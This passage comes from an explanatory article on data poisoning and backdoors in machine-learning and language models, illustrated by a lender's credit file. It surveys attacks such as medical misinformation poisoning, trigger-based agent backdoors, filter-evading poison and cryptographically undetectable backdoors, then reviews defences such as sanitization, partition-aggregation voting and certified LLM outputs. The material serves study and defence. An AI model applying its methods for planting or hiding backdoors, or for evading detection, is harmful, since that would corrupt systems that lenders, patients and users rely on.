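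Poisoned data can do serious damage in medicine even without a trigger. For a study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical articles in the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarizes the study. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they used 2,000 articles to replace one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. Harmful content in the model's output increased by 4.8%. The increase is modest, but a patient who asks an ordinary question could receive a false answer without an attacker supplying a trigger.

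TechSpot reports that the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. This is probably because a benchmark averages over a fixed set of questions from many areas of medicine, so a model can pick up falsehoods about vaccines and still answer nearly all the questions correctly. Neither changing the prompts nor further training on instructions repaired the models.

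The team had more success with a screening program that picks out medical terms in a model's answer and checks the stated relationships between them against a database of established medical knowledge. NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the study, reports a sensitivity of 91.9%, which means the program missed about 8 of every 100 harmful passages. Sensitivity does not measure false alarms, so a program that flagged every answer would score 100%. A hospital would also need to know how many correct answers the program flags, because doctors soon ignore a warning that is usually wrong.

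### Who moves last

Souly et al. and Anthropic argue that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Anthropic adds that attackers were already limited mainly by access to the training data, so learning that 250 documents can be enough helps them less than it helps defenders.

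A defender who inspects the data after the attacker has acted gains little without knowing what to look for. Hu and colleagues wrote some of their poison as ordinary technical prose that stated the rule as a fact, and some as sample conversations in which the agent obeyed the trigger. The prose is harder to filter out, and it also worked far better. For company paths, the largest models scored 92.7% with the prose and 3.2% with the conversations.

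The size of training sets also makes inspection difficult. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a training set of 100 billion tokens contains 100 million of them. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of clean documents, its operators would have to check a million of them to find perhaps 2,500 poisoned ones. If 250 poisoned documents are enough and the filter removes 90% of them, an attacker can plant 2,500 so that about 250 remain. Attackers can also sometimes adapt after the defender acts. A lender that retrains every year gives the broker a chance to see which of last year's applications had an effect. Hu and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's actions before they run is more practical than relying on clean data.

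### Running the test on the lender's model

A lender can run a small version of these experiments on a copy of its own file, kept separate from the system that makes real decisions. It could plant the contractor's 7,413 backdoor, for example, and find out how many altered records it takes to change decisions. The test cannot show whether someone has already planted a different backdoor in the real file, because the lender knows only the trigger it chose.

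He should train models with several amounts of poison, including the largest budget in the threat model, for example 0, 25, 100, 250 and 1,000 records. The models trained without poison show how often weak applications for 7,413 are approved anyway. Testing a single amount would be misleading. If Souly and colleagues had tried only 100 documents, they would have concluded that the attack does not work. Repeating the series on half the file, with the same numbers of poisoned records, shows whether the number or the share of poisoned records matters for this model.

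The tester should run each amount with several seeds and report the lowest and highest results along with the average. Souly and colleagues used five runs for most of their fine-tuning experiments. A conventional credit model often trains in minutes, so the lender could do 20 runs. But pretraining one 4-billion-parameter language model took Hu and colleagues four and a half days on 16 specialised processors, so the lender can test its own fine-tuning but has to ask the model's developer for evidence about pretraining.

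Each trained model should then be tested on three sets of applications held out from training. The first contains weak applications for exactly 7,413, from many kinds of applicant. The second contains the same applications with nearby amounts, such as 7,412 and 7,431, to show how precise the backdoor is. If the model approves these too, the lender is more likely to notice the attack in ordinary use. The third is a normal sample without the trigger, to show whether the lender's routine accuracy check would reveal a problem.

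The tester should run all of this on the finished system, after every later stage of training and with the approval threshold that the lender will use. A backdoor that lowers the estimated chance of default from 20% to 9% changes no decision at a threshold of 8%, but it would get loans approved if the lender later raised the threshold to 10%. The lender should therefore record the estimated chances of default as well as the decisions, and repeat the test whenever it retrains the model.

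## Cleaning the data and the limits on what any learner can promise

A lender that doubts its 50,000 records will usually try to clean them before training a model, because removing suspicious records takes few resources and works with any kind of model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) groups poisoning defences by stage. Defenders can remove suspicious records before training, limit their effect during training, or check the finished model using a small clean dataset.

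### Origins, patterns and outliers

Tracing records to their origin (provenance) catches some poison. If the lender compares every "repaid" label with the payments that reached its own account, it will find the clerk who marked defaulted loans as repaid. The haulage broker's records pass this check, because his clients did repay. But if the file shows who submitted each application, the lender can retrain without his thousand records and see whether its decisions about hauliers change. It could also accept at most 100 training records from any one broker. That would give the threat model a limit that the lender enforces itself, as long as the broker can't register under several names.

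Screening means searching the data for signs of known attacks. A search for exact loan amounts that occur far more often than nearby amounts, and nearly always with the label "repaid", would find the 7,413 backdoor. A contractor who expects that search can evade it with a trigger made of two ordinary values, such as a particular employer and a 31-month term. Screening works better where the facts are already recorded, as in the medical database that NYU Langone's program consulted, but no database lists which borrowers ought to have repaid.

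Outlier removal requires no knowledge of particular attacks. The lender discards records that lie far from the rest, assuming that poisoned records must look odd to change the model much. This also discards the records of honest people with unusual finances, so the model learns less about them.

### The certificate for outlier removal

Steinhardt and colleagues asked how much damage an attacker could do with records that pass such a filter. Their certificate covers a defender who discards every record outside a fixed region and then chooses the parameters with the lowest total loss on the rest. The loss on a prediction is a penalty, never negative, that grows as the prediction gets worse.

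The proof compares the trained model with a reference model, which can be any model of the same type. Training minimises the loss on the whole file, so the trained model's total loss can't exceed the reference model's. The reference model's loss is easy to limit, because the worst an attacker can do to it is to submit copies of whichever allowed record it predicts worst. Since no record has a negative loss, the same limit applies to the trained model's loss on the clean records alone:

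average loss on clean records ≤ R + ε × W

R is the reference model's average loss on the clean records, W is its loss on the worst record that the filter lets through, and ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean records. If R is 0.10, W is 3 and ε is 3%, the average loss is at most 0.19, whatever the attacker adds. Every reference model gives a valid limit, so an algorithm can search for the lowest. It repeatedly finds the worst allowed record for the current model and adjusts the model to fit that record better. The records it collects form a real attack, which shows how close to the limit an attacker can get.

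The size of W depends heavily on the data. Images of 1s and 7s form two well-separated groups, so records that pass a filter around them can do little damage. The film reviews contain almost 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive or negative, so an attacker can add very damaging records that still pass the filter.

The limit holds only if the loss is convex, which ensures that training can't get stuck in a poor solution. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so an attacker might trap their training in a poor solution. Computing R also requires clean data, and a lender that had clean data would not need the filter. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to compare filters at the design stage, and say it does not guarantee the performance of a deployed model.

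The allowed region must also stay fixed, so the 7% bound for the 1s and 7s did not hold for a filter that estimated its centres from poisoned data. The attack put nearly all the poison in one spot, which pulled a centre towards it and tilted the filter's boundary until the poison counted as normal.

### Attacks built to pass the filters

A year later, the same researchers designed attacks to evade such filters. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five common filters, each set to discard the most unusual 5% of each class. Two of the filters measure how far a record lies from the centre of its class, either in all directions or only along the line between the two centres. The others look for records that a model fits badly, that break the main correlations in the data, or that lie far from their nearest neighbours. None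 of the earlier attacks the team tried could evade these filters, but the new ones could evade any of the five. With 3% poisoned data, they raised the error of a spam detector from 3% to 24% and that of the film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

The main trick is to put the poisoned records close together. A fake application looks odd on its own, but among 1,500 near-copies it has many close neighbours, and a model is likely to fit it. Koh and colleagues prove that bunching does not weaken the attack against two standard linear classifiers, including logistic regression, which many lenders use for credit scoring. If the filter's allowed region is fixed and has no dents or holes, copies of just two records, one from each class, can produce any model parameters that another attack could. Deleting duplicates offers little protection, since small random differences disguise the copies. Bunching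 does not help records pass filters that measure distance from a centre, so for those the attacker searches the allowed region for the most damaging records.

Regularisation limits how much any single record can influence a model. Koh and colleagues found that increasing it can make poisoning more damaging, because the model becomes less able to fit the few poisoned records separately from the rest.

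These experiments favour the attacker, who knows the clean data and the test cases in advance. They also leave out human inspection. A person would notice a film review made of random words, but a fake loan application with plausible numbers would be much harder to spot. Filtering worked no better for neural networks in *Witches' Brew* (2020), where the attack made slight changes to photographs. A filter that discarded 500 images removed 248 poisoned ones on average, while discarding 500 at random would have removed 200.

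### A floor under the error

No filter can remove the risk completely, because poison can be identical to honest data. Kearns and Li proved that if an adversary writes a share η of the training examples, no learner that produces a fixed rule can guarantee an error below

η / (1 − η)

with better than even confidence, however much data and computing power it has. The result applies whenever two candidate rules agree about one kind of case and disagree about another, which includes almost anything worth learning.

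Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a short proof that applies easily to the lender. Suppose 50 of its 50,000 records are malicious, so η is 0.1%. Of the 49,950 honest records, 50 come from harbour pilots, whose applications all look the same to the model. Harbour pilots either always repay or always default, and the lender has only the file to tell it which. The attacker adds 50 pilot records with the opposite outcome, so in either case the file shows 50 pilots who repaid and 50 who defaulted. Any fixed rule therefore gets the pilots wrong in one of the two cases. Pilots make up 50 in 49,950 real applicants, so the rule's error rate in that case is at least 0.1001%, which is η/(1 − η). A file ten times larger would not help if the attacker also supplied ten times as many records.

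For a lender that decides 20,000 applications a year, this floor amounts to 20 wrong decisions, probably far fewer than it makes anyway. The floor becomes the main obstacle when the target is one error in a million. Guaranteeing that rate requires fewer than about one malicious record in a million, which few organisations could vouch for. A single malicious record among 50,000 puts the floor at 20 errors in a million.

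The floor is lower for rules that decide some cases by chance. If the lender tosses a coin for each pilot, it gets half of them wrong however pilots behave, which is an error of 0.05%. Cesa-Bianchi and others showed in 1999 that no learner can guarantee less than half the original floor. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives a method that gets arbitrarily close to that half with a reasonable amount of data. Halving the floor does little to meet the strict target, since one bad record in 50,000 still leaves the floor ten times too high. A lender would also struggle to justify random decisions to the pilots.

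A clerk who can overwrite records is more dangerous than a broker who can only add them. If the file contains 100 pilots, the clerk can reverse the labels of 50. The evidence is again evenly split, but this time for a group that makes up 0.2% of applicants. Against this attacker, fixed rules cannot guarantee an error below 2η, and Blanc proves that the best possible guarantee for randomised rules is 1.5η.

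### Assumptions that lower the floor

The harbour pilots are a contrived example, because their group is exactly as large as the attack requires. The proof can use such an example because distribution-free guarantees must hold for every possible mix of applicants. A lender that knows more about its applicants can sometimes promise more. Blanc shows that the limit for randomised rules against the clerk falls from 1.5η to η if the learner also has a trustworthy sample of applications, even without their outcomes. Fixed rules can do about as well as randomised ones if no exact combination of details is common, which is plausible when applications give precise incomes and debts.

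The gain is much larger if chance decides which records go wrong. Suppose a tired clerk gives each record the wrong label with probability η. A rule with true error r then disagrees with the labels at a rate of

η + (1 − 2η) × r

As long as η is below one half, this rate rises with r, so with enough data the rule that best fits the faulty labels is also close to the best rule. Diochnos gives a number of records that is enough to bring the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, when the learner chooses among N rules:

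m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε² (1 − 2η)²)

With a million candidate rules and both ε and δ at 5%, the lender needs about 22,000 records if 10% of the labels are wrong and about 350,000 if 40% are. With enough records, it can make the error as small as it likes, even if an adversary chooses the false labels, provided the records to be mislabeled are selected at random. The clerk who altered 50 labels does lasting harm because he picked whose labels to alter.

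Diochnos's formula assumes that one of the candidate rules is right about every honest record. Under assumptions of this kind, *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) can guarantee that a decision is correct, as well as that poison could not change it. If at most 50 records are bad, the true rule disagrees with at most 50 records. When all the candidate rules that disagree with at most 50 records give an applicant the same answer, that answer must be right. The harbour pilots would get no guarantee, but other applicants might. The assumption is false for loans, since two people with identical applications can fare differently. The guarantee is better suited to tasks with a definite right answer.

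Efficient algorithms may also tolerate much less poison than the theoretical limit. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), Kearns and Li's general efficient method tolerates a poisoned share of roughly log(s)/s, where s is the number of examples the task would need without poison. If s is 10,000, that share is about 0.1%. In *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2009), Klivans, Long and Servedio achieved exponentially higher tolerance for linear rules by making assumptions about how the data are distributed.

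### Means, medians and many columns

Robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad values can't ruin, suggests a way to repair filters whose centres an attacker can shift. Take five incomes of 24, 27, 30, 33 and 36 thousand, whose mean and median are both 30. If someone changes the 24 to 3,000, the mean jumps to about 625 but the median only rises to 33. A larger false value would raise the mean further and leave the median at 33, so medians are also useful for combining ratings from people who might exaggerate. In a file of 50,000 incomes, 25 altered values can move the median by at most 25 places in the sorted list, where neighbouring incomes are nearly equal. An attacker must control about half the values to put the median wherever he likes.

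Records with many columns are harder to protect. If poison shifts each column's median a little, the total error grows with the square root of the number of columns, so the estimated centre can be ten times as far off with 100 columns as with one. Since 2016, researchers have had efficient algorithms that avoid this growth. For well-behaved data, such as bell-shaped data with a known spread, the error stays roughly proportional to the poisoned share, however many columns there are. A small share of poison can move the mean far in some direction only by increasing the spread in that direction, so the algorithms look for a direction with too much spread, remove or downweight the records responsible, and repeat until the spread looks normal. Steinhardt and colleagues caution that such results hold only for specific algorithms, and that they are meant to show good behaviour on very large datasets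 rather than to give a numerical limit for a particular file.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) goes further and allows most of the records to be bad. No single estimate is safe in that case, because the bad records could look like a complete honest dataset. An algorithm can still return a short list of estimates that includes a good one, and can then use a small set of trusted records to identify it. A lender therefore has good reason to keep even a few hundred records whose origin it has checked.

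### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these defences assume that the lender trains its own model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that an outside company hired to train a bank's loan classifier can plant a backdoor in it. The backdoor turns any refusal into an approval after a tiny change to the application, for example in the last digits of the loan amount. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect the backdoor.

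One of their methods works for any model. It uses digital signatures, which are codes that anybody can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company makes the system check whether the last digits of an application's fields form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, the system gives whatever decision the company wants, and otherwise it gives the honest model's decision. To find an application on which the two versions differ, the bank would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe nobody can do in a feasible time. Even a tester who has seen several backdoored applications can't create another. The proof covers only testers who submit applications and see the decisions, so someone who reads the model's code might notice the added check.

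For certain simple neural networks, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even a tester with the complete model and all the training data cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor. To plant one, the company training the model runs the standard algorithm on the bank's own data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. It is still an open question whether the same is possible for other popular training methods.

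This attacker controls the training, and so has far more power than a contractor who only supplies records. Provenance checks and outlier filters do not help, because the bank's data can be clean. The theorem does not show that someone who only poisons data can hide a backdoor equally well. Goldwasser and colleagues think such a backdoor would probably be detectable, because existing methods pick up the statistical traces that poisoned records leave.

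The result also limits what an auditor can certify by examining a finished model. With the same technique, a supplier could deliver a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a perfectly robust one, even though a tiny change to any input would flip its decision. A bank whose model trains in minutes can avoid the problem by training it in-house with its own random numbers. For larger models, the supplier could in principle prove that it ran an agreed algorithm with random numbers from the bank. The proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and doesn't help a bank that also relies on the supplier to choose the algorithm. Some further training by the bank may not help either, since the supplier can build the signature backdoor to survive it.

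### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank can sometimes remove a backdoor that it can't detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 38 and 57, the user picks a random number, say 21, and has the program compute 38 + 21 = 59, then 57 − 21 = 36, and finally 59 + 36 = 95. All three steps are right about 61% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly correct even if the program always gets 38 + 57 wrong.

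The same approach works for a risk score if the true score is close to a weighted sum of the applicant's details. The bank has the model score random applications that each look typical of its applicants, then calculates from those scores what the suspicious application should get, as two points on a straight line determine a third. The bank never gives the model the suspicious application, so the signature hidden in its last digits never reaches the model. Adding random noise to the application is a weaker defence, because an attacker can corrupt the model's scores for all applications close to a chosen one.

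The bank gets nearly the same score whether or not the model had a backdoor, and the scores are accurate on average, though any one score can still be wrong. The proofs don't require the bank to trust the supplied model, because it can check the model's average accuracy directly. They do assume that the true labels lie close to a weighted sum, a polynomial, or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that no such method can be distribution-free. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models. If a weighted sum describes repayment well, the bank can fit one itself in minutes, which is safer than repairing a model from a supplier it doesn't trust.

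## Certifying decisions by splitting the data and taking a vote

A lender that trains its own model can limit how much any single record affects its decisions. In Deep Partition Aggregation, a method proposed by Levine and Feizi, the lender splits its training data into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every new application. Because each record is used to train only one model, the lender can use the vote count to prove how many changed records a decision can withstand.

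### From votes to a certified radius

Suppose the lender splits its 50,000 records into 500 shards of about 100 and trains a small credit model on each. When an application arrives, every model estimates the chance of default and votes to approve if its estimate is under 8%. For one application, 310 vote to approve and 190 to refuse, a lead of 120.

An attacker who adds or deletes one record changes one shard. The proof assumes that this is enough to turn that shard's model from approval to refusal, which costs approval one vote and gives refusal one more. The lead therefore shrinks by at most two per change, and approval is certain to survive k changes if

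lead ≥ 2k + 1

With a lead of 120, the largest k is 59. This certified radius is about 0.12% of the file. A sixtieth change could produce a tie at 250 votes each. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed rule, so the radius would be 60 if that rule favored the leading outcome.

The certificate is exact and has no δ. It holds even if the attacker knows which shard each record will land in, because the calculation already allows for 59 different shards being hit. Unlike the outlier-removal bound, the certificate doesn't require the lender to have a clean file. If someone has already added up to 59 records, the clean file is within 59 changes of the lender's file, so a vote based on the clean file would have produced the same decision.

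### Keeping the shards separate

A record's shard must depend only on the record itself. If the lender put the first 100 records in one shard and the next 100 in another, one new record at the top would push a record across every boundary and change all 500 shards. Levine and Feizi use a hash function, which turns each record's contents into a number that determines the shard. For images, they add up the pixel values. They also sort the records within each shard and fix the random seed, so the same shard always produces the same model.

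An altered record can move to a different shard, so it counts as two changes, and a radius of 59 covers only 29 alterations. The lender can avoid this by hashing something the clerk cannot edit, such as the application's reference number. An altered record then stays in its shard, and the same vote covers 59 alterations.

Data preparation can break the separation between shards without anyone noticing. The training program Levine and Feizi started from scaled each image using averages from the whole dataset, so they changed it to use each shard's own averages. A lender makes the same mistake if it uses all 50,000 records to choose its input fields, rescale incomes or tune the 8% threshold. One bad record could then affect all 500 models, and the proof would no longer apply.

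This certificate does not cover the haulage broker, who gets about 1,000 records into the file. Even a unanimous vote of 500 models has a radius of only 249, and covering 1,000 additions would take at least 2,001 shards of about 25 records each. But the lender could assign applications to shards by hashing the broker's name, which would put all of his applications in one shard. He would then control one vote, however many applications he files. The proof works the same way for brokers as for records, as long as he cannot register under other names. However, shards with a large broker would be bigger than the others and would mostly reflect his clients.

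### More shards, weaker models

The lender can choose the number of shards by measuring certified accuracy on past applications whose outcomes it trusts. Suppose the vote gets eight of ten applications right, with radii of 5, 12, 30, 59, 80, 120, 200 and 240. At a budget of 25 changes, six of the ten decisions are right and have a radius of at least 25, so certified accuracy is 60%. At a budget of 100, it is 30%.

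Levine and Feizi measured this on three standard image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) and 43 types of German traffic sign (GTSRB). The median radius in the table is the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Test | Shards | Images per shard | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
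| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more shards raises the highest possible radius, which is about half the number of shards, but leaves each model with less data to learn from. Digits are so easy to classify that 20 examples per model are enough. Photographs are harder, and with 50 shards, the classifications of half of them withstand only nine changes to the 50,000 training images. Adding more shards lowers that number.

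Having ten possible answers also makes voting more accurate on the digits. With 3,000 shards, a single model is right only half the time, but the vote is right 93% of the time because the wrong votes are spread over nine other digits. A loan decision has only two outcomes, so all the wrong votes go to the same one. If each model is right half the time about a particular applicant, the vote is also right only half the time.

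Very small shards can also produce large certified radii for a useless rule. If 4% of past borrowers defaulted, about two-thirds of shards with ten records contain no defaults. Suppose models trained on those shards approve everybody. With 5,000 ten-record shards, the lender would then approve every applicant, and each approval would have a certified radius of more than 800. Certified accuracy only partly reveals this problem because most borrowers repay, so the lender should report it separately for borrowers who defaulted.

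Rare groups have a similar problem. If the file contains 50 harbour pilots, at most 50 of the 500 models were trained on one. The remaining models, at least 450, classify pilots using what they learned from other people's records, so their decision can be very stable and still wrong. The certificate guarantees only stability, so it does not contradict Kearns and Li's floor, which concerns correctness.

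Some data cannot be split into enough shards to give a useful certificate. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies the method to networks of linked records. When an attacker can change both labels and links, the data are too sparse to split into more than about ten shards in practice, and hardly any certified accuracy remains against even one change.

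### When only the labels are at risk

A lender can do much better against the clerk who only marks defaulted loans as repaid. The applications are trustworthy, so every model can learn from all 50,000, as long as it sees repayment labels only for its own shard. Levine and Feizi first extracted useful features from all the images without their labels, then trained each shard's model on those features. With 1,000 shards, the vote on the photographs was right 89% of the time and had a median radius of 392 changed labels. This method does not help against the clerk who inflates incomes, because false incomes would affect the shared first step and, through it, every model.

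The basic proof is also pessimistic because it assumes that one changed record always flips a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. If every model in the lender's vote needed three changed labels to switch, a tie would take 180 changes instead of 60. When the individual models were robust, a few large shards gave stronger guarantees than many small ones. The exact calculation works only for very wide neural networks and covers only changes to labels.

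### Finite aggregation and the run-off election

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) describes finite aggregation, which splits the data into small buckets and copies each bucket into several training sets in a fixed pattern, so each record reaches several models. The lender could make 8,000 buckets of about six records and copy each bucket into 16 of 8,000 training sets, which again gives every model about 100 records. One bad record then reaches 16 of the 8,000 models, the same share as one out of 500.

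The radius improves because the lender knows which 16 models each bucket feeds and how they voted. An attacker gains nothing from models that already voted to refuse, and very few buckets feed 16 models that all voted to approve. If 62% of the 8,000 models vote to approve and their votes are scattered at random, training 16 times as many models raises the radius only from 59 to about 65.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes how the models vote. A first round finds the two most popular answers, and then every model chooses between those two. Suppose the lender can approve a loan, offer a smaller one, ask for a guarantor or refuse. In the first round, 200 models choose approval, 150 a smaller loan, 75 a guarantor and 75 refusal, so approval leads by 50 and has a radius of 24. If 110 of the 150 models that chose a guarantor or refusal prefer approval to a smaller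 loan, approval wins the second round by 310 to 190, and the radius can rise to 59.

An attacker could also try to eliminate approval in the first round, or advance a third option that would beat approval in the second. Rezaei and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the number of records an attacker would have to change for each route, and certify the smallest of these limits. With only two possible outcomes, the second round repeats the first, so the run-off doesn't help a lender that only approves or refuses.

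A reviewer of the paper suggested a further improvement: training several models on each shard with different seeds and averaging their scores into one vote. The table compares certified accuracies for 1,200 shards of digits and 50 shards each of photographs and traffic signs. Every other method trains 16 times as many models as the plain vote.

| Method | Digits, 400 changes | Photographs, 10 changes | Photographs, 20 changes | Traffic signs, 15 changes |
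| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain vote | 61.8% | 46.4% | 19.4% | 64.1% |
| Finite aggregation | 62.4% | 48.9% | 19.9% | 63.8% |
| Finite aggregation with run-off | 65.3% | 51.2% | 22.1% | 65.5% |
| Averaged models with run-off | 69.7% | 52.7% | 27.5% | 70.6% |

Rezaei and colleagues report that doubling the number of models averaged per shard to 32 raised the photograph result at 20 changes from 27.5% to 47.6%. The same doubling raised the traffic-sign result at 20 changes only from 58.0% to 58.4%, so someone should reproduce the larger jump before anyone relies on it. The run-off alone needs no extra training. With 250 shards of photographs, it took about 3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47 hours for finite aggregation.

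### How much better any method could do

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit that would apply to every defence. If even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean records to decide a case accurately, the paper conjectures that a defence trained on N records can withstand at most about N/n poisoned ones. With that many poisoned records, a random sample of n records contains one on average.

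If the lender's models each need 100 records, the conjectured limit is about 500 poisoned records in 50,000. A vote of 500 models can certify up to 249, so it would already be close to the best possible. But the conjecture leaves the constant factor unspecified, so someone might still find a method that withstands three times as many changes, which would matter a lot to a lender.

The team proved the conjecture for three simplified tasks, but the general case is still unproved. In one of these tasks, the data form k clearly separate groups, and the learner only has to find each group's label. It needs roughly k examples before it is likely to have seen a given group, and an attacker who controls roughly 1/k of the data can falsify that group's label.

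One apparent counterexample is a defence that compares each image with similar training images. It seemed to withstand many more poisoned records than Deep Partition Aggregation, at least where low accuracy was acceptable, but the advantage came from using a learner that needed less data. When Wang and colleagues used the same measure of similarity inside the shard models, the vote did about as well.

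The conjecture therefore suggests using models that need less data. Adding altered copies of the images to the training data reduced the amount of original data each model needed, so the team could use more shards without losing accuracy. The vote then withstood roughly twice as many changes on the photographs and more than three times as many on the traffic signs. A lender might get a similar effect from a simple model with a few inputs that experts chose without looking at the file.

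*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) objects that the conjecture may overstate what an attacker can do to many decisions at once, because different decisions may require different poison. Certified accuracy is pessimistic in the same way, since it lets the attacker spend the whole budget on each test case separately. For photographs in 50 shards and a single changed record, the work on finite aggregation gives a certified accuracy of 67.9%, but at least 68.8% of the decisions would be right under any one attack. (Its name for the first figure is "certified fraction", and it calls the second "certified accuracy", so readers should check definitions before comparing papers.)

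### Voting on text

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token affects everything after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Mihnea Ghitu and Matthew Wicker of Imperial College London have the shard models vote on each token, given the text chosen by earlier votes. The radius for a sentence is the smallest radius of any token in it.

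Stability guarantees that no token changes, and validity guarantees that the model cannot produce a specified harmful output. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request, and 9 choose "Sorry", 7 "I", 4 "Unfortunately" and none "Sure". One changed record could switch a vote and bring "I" level with "Sorry", so the first word has no certified stability. But an attacker who wants "Sure" has to win six votes, four from "Sorry" and two from "I", so the reply is certified against starting with "Sure" for up to five changes. Validity is often the more useful guarantee, but somebody has to list the harmful outputs in advance, and it does not cover harmful replies that are worded differently.

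Ghitu and Wicker tested validity on tool calls, with 50,000 training examples split into 500 shards of 100. They counted every other valid call the agent could have made as harmful. The median radius was 249, the most that 500 shards allow. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, against 40% for the same language model without this training. The median radius and the 67% accuracy are not enough to work out the certified accuracy. If half the calls have a radius of 249 and 67% are right, as few as 17% could be both.

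The vote is also slow. Running one model takes 0.3 seconds, but running all 500 in sequence on one graphics processor takes 150 seconds. With enough processors, a company could run them in parallel in about 0.3 seconds. Training only the last three layers of each model made the vote up to six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

Another experiment divided preference data into 20 shards and trained three language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. A plain vote over 20 shards can certify nine changes only if all 20 models trained on the shards agree. The table gives the range across the three language models.

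| Changed records | First token stable, plain vote | First token stable, run-off | Average stable length in tokens, plain vote | Average stable length in tokens, run-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86–95% | 100% | 5.8–6.3 | 8.0–8.3 |
| 5 | 45–70% | 91–96% | 1.3–2.1 | 3.2–4.5 |
| 9 | 10–46% | 42–62% | 0.3–0.5 | 0.8–1.3 |

The run-off helps much more here than on the image tests, probably because models spread their votes over many possible words. Even so, at nine changes the guarantee covers about one token of the reply. Models can also agree because they have learned little. When Ghitu and Wicker certified five tokens at a time, later parts of the replies had larger radii because the models defaulted to the same standard refusals.

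They also attacked the vote directly, poisoning 10% of the preference data to make the models mention a chosen topic, such as Tesla, after the question "What do you think?". Every shard contained poison, which is far more than a vote over 20 shards can certify against. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time, and the vote cut this to 5.7%. The result is encouraging, but shorter training may explain part of the drop, since each shard's model trained for only 250 steps and the single model for 5,000.

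All these certificates cover only the fine-tuning or preference data. The 500 tool-calling models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in it would reach all of them. This shared origin probably also helps explain why their votes were nearly unanimous. A lender that buys its language model therefore still depends on the developer's evidence about pretraining.

A similar vote can protect a system that looks up documents. Ghitu and Wicker describe a 2024 method by Xiang and others in which the model answers a question separately from each document, and the system then combines the answers. One malicious document can spoil only one answer. But if five of ten retrieved documents are malicious, the harmless ones are not a majority.

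### Triggers in the new application

If a backdoor is triggered by a detail such as a loan amount of exactly 7,413, the lender can run the vote on the application as it arrives, with the trigger in it. The certificate then covers the effect of poisoned records on that exact application. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) argues that this protects against backdoors if the trigger would not have fooled models trained on clean data. A small change in the loan amount probably wouldn't fool them, but the certificate doesn't prove this.

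Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, add the missing proof. For each shard's model, a checking program tries to prove that no trigger of a given size can change its vote. A model without such a proof abstains, and the calculation treats it as if the attacker controlled it:

lead = proven votes for the winner − proven votes for the runner-up − abstentions

Suppose the program can prove 290 of the lender's 310 votes for approval and 180 of the 190 for refusal. The other 30 models abstain, the lead falls from 120 to 80, and the radius drops from 59 to 39. If it can prove only 230 approvals and 140 refusals, the 130 abstentions make the lead negative, and the lender has no certificate even for a clean file.

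In a malware detection test, PECAN reduced the success rate of a backdoor attack from 66.4% to 1.2%. PECAN's results depend heavily on how many models the checking program can verify. Zhang and colleagues used plain four-layer networks for their image tests because the program abstains more often on deeper and more complex ones.

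## Certifying the training process with bounds, noise and privacy

Splitting the file into 500 shards leaves each of the lender's models with about 100 training records. A lender that wants a single model trained on all 50,000 records can instead calculate how far changed records could move that model's parameters. It can also add enough randomness to training that a few changed records hardly affect the likely outcome.

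### An interval for every parameter

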